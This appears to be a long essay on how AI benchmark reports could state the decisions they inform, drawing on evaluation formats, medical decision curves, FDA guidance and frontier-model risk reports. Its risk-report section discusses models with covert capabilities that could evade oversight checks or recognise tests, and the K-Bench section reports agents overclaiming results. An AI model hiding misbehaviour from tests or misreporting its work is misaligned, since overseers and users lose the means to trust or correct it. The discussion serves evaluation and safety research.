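*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) comes closer to a decision rule. STREAM is a checklist for the reports that AI developers publish with new models, and its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that someone could misuse. Under the checklist, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and what would show their conclusions to be false. They should also state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, since results that arrive just before a launch are unlikely to stop it. The checklist ends with a conclusion about the model's capabilities or risk, and the company's safety framework determines what the company must do next. STREAM also covers only reporting, so a developer can satisfy it by describing a weak test honestly.

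### Decision linkage in Evaluation Cards

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) ask about the action most directly, but only in their framework, which lists what an evaluation report should contain. The other part of their project is a website that collects published results and shows what is missing from them.

The framework comes from a review of 52 papers selected from 748 candidates. Two reviewers independently classified the 730 recommendations in them, with close agreement (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.865). The team then grouped the recommendations by stage: design, preparation, execution, later use and publication. Transparency and accountability were among the aims of 78% of the recommendations, while only 5% concerned monitoring after deployment. The database search ended in mid-2025, so the review misses later work such as the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2 from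 NIST, the US standards agency.

The design stage includes a "Decision linkage" item, worded "Which concrete decisions are informed by results, and what outcomes would trigger specific actions". Examples include shipping a model, redesigning it and stepping up monitoring. This goes a little further than Mansouri and Arai's proposal, because a publisher would have to commit to which action each outcome would trigger.

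The item stayed in the framework. The website takes most of its fields from two existing sources: a set of BenchmarkCards that a language model drafts from papers and code repositories, and Every Eval Ever, a shared database with a standard format for evaluation runs. Neither source has a field for a decision or an action. The fields that Reuel and colleagues added cover other matters, such as whether anyone still maintains a benchmark.

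Reuel and colleagues left such items out because the website includes only what is likely to appear in published documents. They set this limit because earlier forms required a lot of extra work from evaluators and few people used them. They also decline to judge whether a score is good enough for a particular deployment, since that depends on the context. Both choices are sensible for a site that gathers existing records, but they mean the site alerts readers to a missing temperature setting and not to a missing action.

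Anyone can propose a new field, but the project's rules require a written proposal, 21 days of public comment and no blocking objection from the steering group. Getting publishers to fill in new fields may be harder. In June 2026, two voluntary fields, one for a benchmark's maintenance status and one for a link to a plan registered in advance, were empty for every benchmark, although both fields were new.

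The table compares the formats on the four things that a report for deployment should state.

| Format | Action | Evidence | Settled share | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval Factsheets | Broad purpose | Data, judge, procedure | No | Known limitations, in words |
| BenchmarkCards | Goal, audience, out-of-scope uses | Data, metrics, calculation | No | Limitations, in words |
| STREAM | Results that would rule a capability in or out | Test items, grading, prompting, human baselines | No | Uncertainty, disagreements, what would refute the conclusion |
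| Every Eval Ever | No | Scores, settings, optional file of item-level results | No | Statistical uncertainty (optional) |
| Evaluation Cards: framework | Decision linkage | Every stage of the evaluation | No | Uncertainty and limits to validity |
| Evaluation Cards: website | Goal, audience, out-of-scope uses | Fields from BenchmarkCards and Every Eval Ever | No | Missing fields, conflicting scores |

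Most of these formats are older than Mansouri and Arai's paper, so the column of noes doesn't mean that anyone rejected the idea. The last column shows what publishers offer instead. Readers can learn from a list of limitations that something is uncertain, but not how many of their decisions it affects. For example, the ImageNet card puts label errors at about 5%, but users can't tell from this which classifications to trust.

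### The path behind a score

The website is more helpful for pinning down the evidence. People often quote a score with only a model and a benchmark, as in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". Reuel and colleagues replace the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that someone publishes together | Artificial Analysis |
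| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Someone who wants a model for geometry can then see whether a score covers geometry. The path also keeps readers from confusing results that share a name but come from different subsets or scoring rules.

The site attaches four signals to the results. Reuel and colleagues chose them after interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. They recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and most worked in North America or Europe.

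The **reproducibility** flag marks results with missing settings. Every result needs the temperature and the maximum output length. Results for agents also need the software used to run the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

**Completeness** is the share of 28 documentation fields that a benchmark's record fills:

$$C(b) = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{f} s(f,b)$$

Here $s(f,b)$ is 1 if field $f$ is filled in for benchmark $b$ and 0 if it is empty. For a field with several parts, $s(f,b)$ is the fraction of parts filled in.

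**Provenance** shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and which risks the benchmark relates to.

**Comparability** is a flag for scores that disagree. The site raises it when the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same model and metric is more than 5% of the metric's range:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}} > 0.05$$

Three organisations report GPT-5's accuracy on MATH-500, and their scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The site flags the gap because it is 14.2% of the possible range, which exceeds the site's threshold. That threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling noise. On a 40-question test, a difference of three correct answers is enough to cross it.

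A result can pass all four checks and still settle nothing, as a fully documented pass on SWE-bench Verified would.

### What the audit found

By 4 June 2026 the website held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues used it to audit how people report evaluations. Their three main figures warrant different degrees of caution.

Of the 50,461 results in the database, counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, 96.5% lack at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. Maximum output length is missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. These figures describe only what reached the database, partly through automatic copying from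 leaderboards, so settings published in a separate paper may be missing. A buyer looking at the leaderboard would not see those settings either.

The second figure, a median completeness of 10.7%, equals three fields out of 28. It probably reflects how many benchmarks have a card more than how well their creators documented them. Most of the 28 fields come from the cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card score 93% and the rest score 11%. A benchmark with a thorough paper but no card would therefore look almost undocumented. The 93% may overstate how complete the documentation is, because the software that drafts the cards checks whether their contents are accurate, not whether they leave out something important.

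The third finding is that only one party reports the result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. The exact figure depends on matching names across sources. In a hand check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software was right about 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. It tends to treat similar names as different, so independent checks are probably less rare than the figure suggests, though they must still be uncommon.

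Scores from different organisations often differ. The comparability flag applies to 94 of the 181 cases in which more than one organisation reported the same metric. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, 82 of 172 models have scores that differ by more than 5 points between sources. QwQ-32B has a score of 76.4 from Artificial Analysis, 70.4 from the benchmark's own leaderboard and 12.0 from one run by Hugging Face. Someone who looked up only one of these scores could reach the wrong conclusion about the model, even if MMLU-Pro suited their purpose.

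### Why outsiders need item-level results

A reader can't calculate a settled share from a published average. Suppose a test labels 50 compounds "safe" and 50 "unsafe", and is right about 90 of the 100. The ten mistakes could fall in different places:

| | Mistakes among 50 labelled "safe" | Mistakes among 50 labelled "unsafe" | Accuracy | Settled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0% |
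| Test 2 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

The two tests have the same published accuracy. A chemist could keep every compound that the second test labelled safe on the list, but couldn't be sure whether any compound was safe from the first test's results.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes a broader case for publishing results for each question. Every evaluation already records the questions, the test conditions, and the model's responses and scores, but most publishers discard these records once they have the average. Without them, nobody else can find faulty questions or check what a benchmark measures. The paper compares 66 older models on MMLU with 72 newer ones on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark designed to be harder. The newer models' scores are markedly higher, and averages can't show whether these models are more capable or had seen the questions in training.

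To show that publication is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received, so researchers can check whether a change in wording might explain a different result.

Developers could train on the published questions, but the paper treats this as a manageable problem compared with acting on claims that nobody can check. For the settled share, publishers can avoid the problem by releasing only a count of how many candidates with each record call for each action, because the calculation needs nothing else. For either test in the example, that is four numbers, and publishing them discloses nothing about the compounds. But the counts are tied to the publisher's choice of evidence and action, so a reader who wants a different threshold,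 or who thinks the publisher's bins were too wide, needs the individual records. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body and publish its statement. Such a body could also compute the settled share.

Item-level results are often not enough, because they may not include the right action for each item. For example, SWE-bench Verified publishes the outcome for every problem, but not the maintainers' verdicts that METR had to collect.

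None of the formats in the table has a field for the output of BenchCert, the tool that calculates these shares. Reuel and colleagues also leave BenchCert out of the 15 earlier formats and tools they compare with their own. Mansouri and Arai's paper was only about a month old at the time, so BenchCert's absence is weak evidence about whether people will adopt it.

### An illustrative report

The following report is an illustration. The benchmark, the model and all the numbers are fictional.

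| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 70% of 1,000 patches passed the tests |
| System | Model M, version 3.1, in scaffold S, one attempt per issue |
| Action | Merge the patch without human review, or send it back |
| Right action | The verdict of a project maintainer who read the patch without seeing its test result |
| Evidence | Test result; whether the patch changes one file or several |
| Counts | Failed: 300 patches, none worth merging. Passed, one file: 450 patches, 360 worth merging. Passed, several files: 250 patches, 100 worth merging |
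| Settled share | 30% (the failed patches, all "send back") |
| Ambiguous share | 70% |
| Error rate of the best rule | 19% if both mistakes are equally bad ($\rho$ = 0.41) |
| Next measurement | The project's full test suite, at $0.50 per patch |
| Completion curve, per 1,000 new patches | $0 settles 30%; $350 settles 40%; $24,350 settles 100%, including maintainers' reviews at $40 each |
| Limits | Python projects only. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of failing patches could be worth merging |
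| Item-level data | Evidence and verdict for every patch, free to download |

A company that saw only the 70% pass rate might let the model merge every patch that passes, and 240 of those 700 patches would be bad. With the full report, the company could instead send back the 300 failures unread, which would save $12,000 in reviews. Running the full test suite on the other 700 costs $350 and, in this example, identifies another 100 bad patches, which saves another $4,000 in reviews.

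Readers can also use the counts to weigh the two kinds of mistake for themselves. If rejecting a good patch does one unit of harm and merging a faulty one does ten, merging all 450 one-file patches would do 900 units of harm and sending them all back would do 360, so the company shouldn't merge even these patches unread. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it could merge them all and accept that a fifth are faulty.

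The maintainers' verdicts make up most of the cost of such a report. At $40 each, 1,000 verdicts cost $40,000, and they apply to one version of one model. A publisher could pay for fewer, but the guarantee would be weaker.

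## Tests tied to a stated action in medicine and frontier-model safety

The company in that illustration could use the published counts to weigh faulty merges against lost good ones. Medical statisticians have had a standard method for weighing such errors since 2006, when Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis. It judges a model by what would happen to patients if doctors acted on its predictions. Developers of the most capable AI models also tie their tests to an action, because a result can determine which safeguards a model needs. Their job is harder because they are mostly trying to prevent events that have never happened, whereas a doctor can eventually find out who had cancer.

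### Net benefit

A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy starts with a threshold probability, $p$, the lowest risk of cancer at which she would order one. Like the triage nurse's cutoff, this threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 20%.

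The net benefit of acting on a model at that threshold is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $TP$ is the number of treated patients who have the disease, and $FP$ is the number of treated patients who don't. At a 10% threshold the last factor is 1/9, so nine needless biopsies cancel out one cancer found. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that researchers compare the result with two strategies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. A decision curve plots all three against the threshold.

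Older measures can leave a doctor unsure which model to use. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a random patient with cancer a higher risk than a random patient without it. It depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too low.

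An invented example shows how much that can matter. Two models each sort the same 1,000 men, 200 of whom have cancer, into risk groups:

| Model | Men in group | Predicted risk | Men with cancer | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50% | 100 | 67% |
| A | 350 | 8% | 80 | 23% |
| A | 500 | 1% | 20 | 4% |
| B | 600 | 30% | 180 | 30% |
| B | 400 | 5% | 20 | 5% |

A doctor with a 10% threshold will biopsy only the first 150 men if she trusts model A, but 600 if she trusts model B.

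| Strategy | AUC | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | F1 | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.82 | 100 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| Model B | 0.69 | 180 | 420 | 0.45 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Biopsy everyone | – | 200 | 800 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Biopsy no one | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A ranks the men much better, but at a 10% threshold it is worse than having no model and biopsying everyone. The harm comes from the middle group, whose predicted risk of 8% is below the threshold, so the doctor does not biopsy them and misses 80 cancers. If A's probabilities were corrected, she would biopsy that group too, and A's net benefit would rise to 0.144, the highest of all the options.

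If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1 and a needless biopsy as a loss of $p/(1-p)$, net benefit equals the share of patients with the disease minus the average loss described earlier, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. The settled share is zero for both models because all five risk groups contain men with and without cancer, and a doctor who waited for an unmixed group would never use either model. Yet compared with biopsying everyone, using model B misses 20 cancers and avoids 380 needless biopsies, which is a good trade if one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless biopsies.

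### Guidance and objections

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical AI against two criteria in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model gets its best expected score by using the correct probabilities. Second, it should either be purely statistical or evaluate decisions in a way that correctly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

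Model A scores higher on F1 in the example because F1 counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equally, although the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad. F1 is also the main metric on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, where two models with the same F1 supported shortlists of very different lengths. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and the spread of predicted risks for patients with and without the disease.

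The main objection to net benefit is that nobody knows the right threshold. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, says that the benefit of a correct decision to treat and the harm of a mistaken one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says their ratio is subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. In the example, a doctor should choose model B if they think a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, but model A if they think it is four times as bad.

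Plotting a range of thresholds shows readers where the choice changes, but someone still has to pick the range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds from 5% to 20%, on the grounds that these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. That range implies that a missed haemorrhage is between 4 and 19 times as bad as an unneeded intervention. But the usual bleeding rate doesn't affect how bad either mistake is. If close monitoring is a small enough burden, a 2% threshold may be sensible.

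Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is in the test data. Suppose researchers tested model B on 500 men with cancer and 500 without, to make sure they had enough cancers. At a 10% threshold, biopsying everyone would have a net benefit of 0.444 and the model 0.421. They would therefore reject a model that helps in the clinic, where one man in five has cancer. *Weighted metrics are required* uses weights to correct the calculation for studies that oversample cases in this way. A benchmark with balanced classes has the same problem.

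The basic formula also leaves out the cost of obtaining the prediction. At a 10% threshold, model B's advantage over biopsying everyone is 0.022 per patient, equivalent to finding one extra cancer for every 45 men. If the model needs an expensive scan, the clinic has to decide whether that benefit is worth paying for 45 scans.

### Context of use

A drug company that wants to rely on an AI model in an application has to persuade a regulator that the model is good enough. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the company begin with a question of interest and then define the model's context of use, meaning its role in answering that question and the scope of that role. The company may propose another approach.

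In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The company wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The question of interest is which participants are low-risk, and the context of use is that the model's output alone will determine who goes home. Together, these describe the deployment action in enough detail to test it.

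How much evidence the company needs depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Both are high in the trial example. In the agency's other example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release. A wrong fill could still hurt someone, but the model poses less risk because the decision doesn't depend on it alone.

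If the evidence is too weak, the guidance lets the company collect more data, rebuild the model, add controls, or give the model a smaller role alongside other evidence. Otherwise the company has to revise or abandon that context of use. For the trial, abandoning it would mean that everyone stays in hospital, as before. A benchmark publisher whose evidence doesn't settle most decisions could likewise propose a smaller role for the score, such as choosing which patches a maintainer should read first.

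### When a test cannot rule a capability out

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy on what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. It names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

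Decisions are difficult when the tests don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but applied them as a precaution because its tests, which had clearly ruled out the dangerous capability in earlier models, could no longer do so. Minimax regret would lead to the same choice, because blocking some legitimate questions from biologists with unneeded filters is a small loss compared with helping someone make a weapon.

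The precaution settles what to do with one model, but the developer still lacks a working test. Solving a set of tasks shows that a model is at least that capable. To show that it isn't capable of more, evaluators need tasks that it fails and some assurance that those failures reflect the limits of its ability.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and would have needed to develop more hard tasks to get one from testing alone. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement drew on the trend from earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and mistakes the model made, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task.

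Anthropic's tests had the same problem. Its February 2026 risk report rated the risk from models automating research "very low". By then most of its autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be informative, and the capability finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

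Harder tests take time to write, and models keep improving in the meantime. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Requiring a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. A framework that checks only whether a model has crossed a threshold would miss such a gap.

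### A claim, its evidence and the remaining doubt

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as a series of graded claims. Its overall claim is that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2 was low. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, tests of the new models' behaviour, and monitoring of how staff use them.

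Much of this evidence is that nobody has seen severe misalignment. The argument therefore depends on the first claim in the series, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to get around the checks Anthropic relies on). A model that behaves well and one that hides its bad behaviour perfectly would form a mixed group, because they would produce the same test record although only one is safe to deploy.

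Some invented numbers show how much depends on that claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model is dangerously misaligned, the tests would catch such a model with probability $d$, and a safe model always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d) + 0.9}$$

The chance falls to 1.1% if the tests catch 90% of such models, and to 5.3% if they catch half. If they catch only a tenth, it is 9.1%, barely lower than before. Anthropic lists doubts of this kind among the report's limitations, saying that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that the models may more often recognise that they are being tested.

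METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples withheld from the public version.

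The review was fairly light. METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed only minor wording and details of method. METR agreed with the conclusion because it judged the model too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model may be safe even if it is misaligned, but its successor may not be so weak, so the July verdict can't simply be applied to the next model. Good evidence about the training or the monitoring might have carried over in part.

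In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful for deciding whether to keep a model available, but it doesn't yet exist when a developer is deciding whether to release one.

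In November, METR published a second review, this time of the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even with extensive non-public data, an outside evaluator couldn't determine whether the models had reached the threshold.

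Readers are in an even worse position. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

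Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against building up standards this way. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence than audit the claims companies make now. Gathering evidence first seems right, since medicine had data on outcomes before it had decision curves, and a stated threshold is of limited use while nobody agrees on how to tell whether a model has crossed it.

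### What happens when the evidence does not decide

The three settings deal with doubt in different ways:

| | Diagnostic model | AI in a drug application | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Doctor and patient, though researchers choose the range in published studies | The company proposes a use and the FDA judges the evidence | The developer |
| Who bears the cost of ambiguity | Patients, through needless treatment or missed disease | The company, which has to gather more evidence, and patients who wait longer for a drug | Users, if safeguards block harmless requests; the public, if safeguards are missing |
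| What happens by default | The doctor's usual practice | The model gets a smaller role or none | Whatever the developer's policy provides |

Keeping the current practice when the evidence for a model is weak isn't always cautious. A clinic that already biopsies everyone will continue to do so, which harms the men who didn't need a biopsy. Decision curve analysis at least compares the model with biopsying everyone, so readers can see how much harm that default does.

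A frontier developer can change both the threshold and the default. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, since a threshold that seemed clear two years ago may be hard to apply to a current model. But a developer that revises a threshold as its models approach it is like an evaluator who picks $R$ after seeing the predictions.

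Version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy made a larger change to what the company does by default when it can't give enough assurance about risk. The policy critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects that it dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop in that case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and points to safety measures that cost the company money, including its strong biological safeguards.

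Flexibility has some value when the tests are this poor, because a fixed rule tied to a saturated test could block a harmless model. But it also gives developers less reason to collect better evidence, because they can go ahead on their own judgement when the evidence is weak. A drug company in that position can't use its model as planned, so it has a strong reason to improve its evidence. Bad publicity and a developer's own staff may still push the developer to do the same.

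The four items that Mansouri and Arai want benchmarks to report don't include the default for unsettled cases. For the coding patches, holding unsettled patches for a maintainer and merging them after 24 hours would be very different policies with the same settled share. A publisher could add the default to the stated action in one sentence.

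## Whether such reports should replace rankings

The illustrative report on coding patches has thirteen rows and would cost its publisher $40,000 in maintainers' time. A ranking fits in one column, and nearly anyone can read it. Someone who wants reports to replace rankings has to argue something like this:

1. People act on benchmark scores.
2. A score often leaves open what they should do.
3. A report with the proposed fields would show where it does.
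4. People who knew this would make better decisions.

### How much people rely on scores

Few people seem to choose a model just because it tops a leaderboard. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer-science researchers, six of them students, for *The Trust Paradox*. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they trusted, and five knew little or nothing about language-model leaderboards before the study.

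The paper's main finding is that all eight people distrusted leaderboards but used them as "weak priors" for narrowing the choice. This is hard to reconcile with the five who barely knew about leaderboards, and by the paper's own count, only three people used them as a filter.

*More than Marketing?* draws on interviews with 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. Researchers often treated a better score as a success in itself, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. In product and policy work, a low score could keep a model from being deployed, but a high score wasn't enough to get one deployed. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark.

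So the first premise is too strong if it means that people deploy whichever model scores highest. But ruling a model out is also an action, and a low score can be a bad reason for it. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tested models on a clinical diagnosis benchmark whose format was new to the models. The models did poorly at first, but after brief training on the benchmark's questions they were about as accurate as human doctors. A hospital that relied on the first score would have rejected models it could have adapted.

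Companies also work hard to publicise scores, presumably because somebody responds to them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. For 63.2% of these benchmarks, only one company highlighted a result, which leaves a buyer with little to compare it to. Companies also disagreed about which abilities the same benchmark tests. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement.

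Investors also respond to rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that an underdog's win on reasoning benchmarks shook global stock markets.

Some buyers avoid the problem by writing their own tests. According to Fortune (2025), Salesforce built an internal benchmark for the work its customers do, such as finding sales leads and summarising service cases. A smaller company may have to rely on public scores, at least to decide which models to try.

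### A top score and an empty folder

The second premise is easier to defend. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientific work. Each model received the user's first message, any attached files and the same set of tools. Three language models then scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits.

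The model with the highest average, gpt-5.6-sol, left no output file in 37.1% of its runs, compared with 17.4% for the runner-up, claude-opus-5. A laboratory that needed scripts and data tables could easily regret buying the top-ranked model.

| | gpt-5.6-sol | claude-opus-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from all three judges | 8.04 | 7.62 |
| Average score without gpt-5.6-sol as a judge | 8.1 | 8.2 |
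| Runs that left no file | 37.1% | 17.4% |
| Runs that most judges called fully successful | 71% | 75% |
| Assessments that found overclaiming | 6% | 33% |
| Tasks that only this model solved | 7 | 14 |

Some users only wanted a written answer, so an empty folder doesn't always mean a failed run. Since the judges called 71% of gpt-5.6-sol's runs fully successful, at least 8% of its runs must have left an empty folder and still been judged successful. A buyer would want to know how often a request needed a file and didn't get one.

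First place is also doubtful. One of the three judges was gpt-5.6-sol itself, which gave claude-opus-5 an average of 6.40, while the other two gave it more than 8 and ranked it first. No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows whether scientists would agree with the judges about what is acceptable.

Which K-Bench result matters depends on what the buyer will do with the output. Someone who needs files would look at the third row and choose claude-opus-5, while someone who plans to use the model's conclusions without checking them would look at the fifth row and choose gpt-5.6-sol. An empty folder is also easy to notice, and the user can run the request again, whereas an exaggerated finding may end up in a paper. The average score shows none of this. One could object that K-Bench only shows the need for a few more columns, since Brueckner and colleagues found the empty folders by counting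 files, without evidence groups or a settled share. But if the action were stated, the publisher would at least know which columns to print.

### Rankings that survive a new test

Still, many buyers have already decided to use a model and only need to know which one is best. For them the order matters more than the scores, and benchmarks have a good record of getting the order right. Hardt makes this case in his essay. He accepts the usual complaints, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and that results transfer badly to the real world, but he calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks because they hold up on new data even when the scores don't.

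The best evidence comes from image recognition, where models scored 11% to 14% lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set but kept their order. The researchers who rebuilt the set attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models. This counts against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, because newer models had had more time to benefit from such tuning.

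Rankings also hold under bigger changes to the dataset. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, ranks popular models in largely the same order as ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to differ from ImageNet as much as possible while matching its size. When they trained six well-known ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

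ImageNot is strong evidence about which model design to train. It is weaker evidence about which finished model to buy, because the researchers trained new models on the new data instead of testing existing ones on it. The rebuilt test set is closer to the buyer's situation, because researchers used it to test existing models.

Even a ranking that holds perfectly on new data is enough for only some deployment decisions. Suppose model A classifies 92% of a shop's old product photographs correctly and model B classifies 88%. On a new and harder set, they score 80% and 75%. A is better on both sets, so if the shop is going to use one of them, it should choose A. But if the shop needs 90% accuracy, A is good enough for the old photographs and neither model is good enough for the new ones.

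Rankings also don't show how much better the best model is. When experts gave ImageNet pictures every label that applied, instead of just one, the gaps between models shrank. A buyer who has to pay extra for the best model needs to know how much better it is on the buyer's own task.

### Do language models keep their order?

Language-model benchmarks disagree much more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

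$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a $\tau$ of 1, and unrelated ones have a $\tau$ of about 0. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked roughly a quarter of the pairs in opposite orders. Choosing a benchmark close to one's own task doesn't reliably help, since the $\tau$ between the two maths benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.55.

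Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had simply seen more material like the test during training. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. To even things out, the researchers gave every model the same preparation:

1. They chose benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 training examples.
2. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set, at three different learning rates.
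3. They kept the version that did best on separate validation data, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.
4. They tested each of these on its benchmark and ranked the models again.

| | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average $\tau$ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties | 76% | 88% |
| $\tau$ between the maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
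| Variance that the first component explains | 70% | 86% |

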